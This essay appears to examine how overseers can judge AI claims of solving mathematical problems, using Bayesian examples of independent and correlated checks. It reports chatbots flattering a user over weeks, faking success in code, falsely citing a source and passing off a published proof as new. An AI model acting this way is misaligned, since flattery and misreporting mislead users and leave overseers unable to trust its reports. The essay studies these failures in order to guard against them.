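A model sometimes presents an old proof without its source. Bubeck and colleagues include a "cautionary tale" from two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who asked GPT-5 a question they had wondered about for years. It first defended a wrong answer with faulty arguments, and falsely stated that one of them had asked the question on a website and received that answer. When they challenged it, it produced an elegant and correct proof. They rightly accepted the proof but thought it was new, and later learned that Noga Alon had published the same one nearly three years earlier.

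The mistake recurred that Christmas, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Kevin Barreto, a student, announced that a model had solved Erdős problem 333 by itself. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had published a solution in 1977. Barreto admitted the error, said it was the second time, and asked everyone to search the literature more carefully.

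OpenAI was more careful with its disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. It released the proof with a companion paper in which nine mathematicians commented on whether the proof was correct and how much it mattered. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026), Bloom was one of them.

### Three weeks with a chatbot

In the paper on GPT-5, the mathematician Timothy Gowers writes that when he offers models a sketchy idea, they tend to tell him it works and add details that don't survive close scrutiny. Many users, unlike Gowers, can't check those details themselves.

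DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reprints a New York Times investigation of one such user. In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a recruiter who hadn't finished high school, asked ChatGPT to explain pi. The chatbot soon called his vague ideas about numbers that change over time "revolutionary". Over three weeks and about 300 hours, it persuaded him that they had founded a new kind of mathematics and used it to break the encryption that protects payments. It first wrote real programs to do this, but when they made little progress, it faked success.

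Brooks doubted his theory and asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times. ChatGPT reassured him every time, although the theory was worthless. Reassurance is evidence for a theory only if the chatbot would have answered differently about a worthless one, so even 50 reassurances were not evidence that Brooks was right.

The mathematician Terence Tao told the newspaper that the conversation mixed the precise technical meanings of words with looser ones, which makes mathematicians suspicious. He added that chatbots' long, polished replies, often in numbered lists, look rigorous. Brooks didn't have the training to recognize that this appearance could be misleading.

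Brooks stopped believing in the discovery partly because most of the experts he contacted didn't reply. At ChatGPT's urging, he had written to security professionals and government agencies, and the one mathematician who answered asked for proof. Puzzled by the silence, he described the discovery to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which put the chance of its being true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He then confronted ChatGPT, which wrote after a long exchange that the discovery wasn't real.

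Milton (2026) reports in *Man vs. Machine* that Brooks had already consulted Gemini once. That time his prompts were leading, and Gemini replied that if the theory worked, he would be a modern-day Einstein. The reply comforted him for a while, although it addressed only how important the theory would be, not whether it was true. On 24 May he started a new chat, presented the discovery as a hypothetical, and asked for the odds that it was wrong.

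The reporters gave excerpts from the original conversation to Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and had them write the next reply. Both went along with the discovery, as ChatGPT had, no matter where in the conversation they joined. So Gemini's second answer didn't come from its being a better model, and a second model is not much of a check if it starts from the first one's account of events.

One case can't show how often this happens, or how much of it was due to the chatbot. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, and thought Brooks's cannabis use was significant. Brooks, who is now suing OpenAI, disagrees about the cannabis, and his therapist didn't think he was psychotic.

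Some later models handle such conversations better. In a 2026 study reported by 404 Media, researchers posed as a user with delusions to test five models, which Slashdot lists. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were the safest, and Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro were the riskiest. The safer models responded more cautiously as the conversation went on.

### What a claim is worth

How much an overseer should believe a claim depends on three things: how often the model succeeds, how often it claims success when it has succeeded, and how often it does so when it has failed. If these are s, a and b, then

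P(solved, given a claim) = s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

Suppose a hypothetical model makes 1,000 attempts at a problem and succeeds in 100 of them. It claims success on 95% of the successes and 60% of the failures, which makes 95 true claims and 540 false ones, so about 15% of its claims are true. Someone who considered only how often the model claims success when it succeeds might guess that 95% of its claims are true.

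Now suppose a check passes 95% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If the check is independent, meaning that it is no more likely to miss the errors the model missed than to miss other errors, it leaves 90 true claims and 54 false ones, so a claim that passes is right 63% of the time.

A check that shares the model's errors helps much less. Suppose it can't detect the errors in half of the false claims, so it passes all of those and 10% of the rest.

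| Invented example | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Claims of success | 95 | 540 | 15% |
| After one independent check | 90 | 54 | 63% |
| After two independent checks | 86 | 5 | 94% |
| After one check with shared errors | 90 | 297 | 23% |
| After two checks with the same shared errors | 86 | 273 | 24% |

A hurried human reader can also be a weak check. Wen's evaluators passed 41% of wrong answers before the approval training and 65% after it. If readers passed 95% of true claims and passed false ones at the first of those rates, 29% of the claims they passed would be true. At the second rate, only 20% would be.

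The success rate matters just as much. If the model solved half of the problems it tried, its claims would be right 61% of the time before any check and 94% of the time after passing one independent check. If it solved 1%, the figures would be 1.6% and 13%. An overseer can therefore have good reason to believe the model when it claims to have proved a routine lemma, but almost no reason to believe the same claim about a famous conjecture.

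In practice, a model's claim to have solved a problem can be even weaker evidence than in the example. Only 6.5% of the graded Erdős solutions from Feng and colleagues correctly answered the intended question.

### Rules for overseers, and what they cost

An overseer can estimate these quantities only from records. The first record to keep is a forecast for every problem, written down before the attempt along with the exact problem statement, the tools, the budget and the person who will judge the result. Without such a record, nobody would know that the forecasts for the 87 scored conjectures averaged 62% while the model solved 10%. Collecting forecasts takes almost no effort, but somebody has to determine whether each attempt succeeded, which could take years for an open problem.

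The overseer also needs to count every attempt, including those that produced nothing. According to Quanta Magazine, Google DeepMind did this in May 2026, when it reported that an agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. That 2.5% success rate applies only to problems that somebody had already written in formal logic. Companies may not want to publish their failures, and hobbyists who paste problems into a chatbot rarely keep a tally.

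*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading Feng and colleagues' 13 out of 700 as a success rate, since the 13 include solutions found in the literature and nobody had checked that all 700 problems were open. To measure a rate of discovery, an overseer has to record whether each successful answer was new.

An overseer should also score the model's past claims, since they show directly how often its claims are right, but it is difficult to get enough of them. If 15 of a model's 20 past claims were right, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 91%. By the time experts have judged a few hundred more, the developer will probably have replaced the model, and the old record may not apply to the new one.

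Rewarding admissions of failure may be the most effective of these rules. If the model in the invented example claimed success on 10% of its failures instead of 60%, its claims would be right 51% of the time without any check, and those that passed an independent check would be right 91% of the time. Developers can reward such admissions in training, and users can at least avoid insisting on a complete proof. But a model that learns to admit failure may also withhold good solutions. If it also claimed only 60% of its successes, its unchecked claims would be right 40% of the time instead of 51%, and the overseer would not learn of 40 of the 100 solutions.

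Users also have a reason to understate a problem's difficulty. Barreto and his friend Liam Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress on a problem if they told it the answer was unknown, so they led it to believe the problem was easier than it was. Such prompts may produce more solutions, but they also give the model less reason to doubt a bad one. An overseer should therefore ask to see the prompt along with the proof.

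Whoever checks the claim should start with a neutrally worded question, without seeing the conversation that produced the claim, and search for earlier solutions before anyone calls the result new. This makes the check slower, and the checker might reject a sound but unusual idea because they haven't seen the explanation that made sense of it.

### The cost of delay

People who object to strict checking point out that it delays true discoveries. Within days of the unit distance result, mathematicians had used related techniques to solve other important problems, so withholding the proof for months would have delayed those solutions too. Strict rules could also exclude people. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the solutions he gets from models, but he found mathematicians willing to check them and is now a co-author, with Tao and others, of a paper that resolves Erdős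 problem 1196. Publishing a claim is also a way to get it checked, as Barreto found within hours.

These are good reasons not to require a full check before anyone may post a result. But if experts' time is scarce, false claims also cause delays. Bloom describes papers of 100 to 200 pages in which AI generated the proof, checked it and wrote the text, and says "no human has read it, and no human is going to read it".

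In the invented example, an expert who reads one claim a day would need 635 days to read all of them, and a true claim would wait 318 days on average. An automatic, independent check beforehand would reduce the number of claims to 144 and the average wait to 72 days, but it would also wrongly reject five true claims. A check that shared the model's errors would leave 387 claims and an average wait of 194 days.

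How strict to be also depends on what happens if the claim is false. Acting on a claim pays, on average, when

P(true) × gain if true > P(false) × loss if false

If a claim has a 63% chance of being true, acting on it is worthwhile as long as the loss if it's false is less than about 1.7 times the gain if it's true. At 15%, the loss has to be less than about a fifth of the gain. Posting a proof on a forum, labeled as unchecked, might meet even the second condition, because a false proof would waste only some hours of a few readers' time. Warning governments that their encryption is broken wouldn't meet it. The overseer can also keep the rejected claims, with the reason for each rejection, so that somebody can reopen a true one later.
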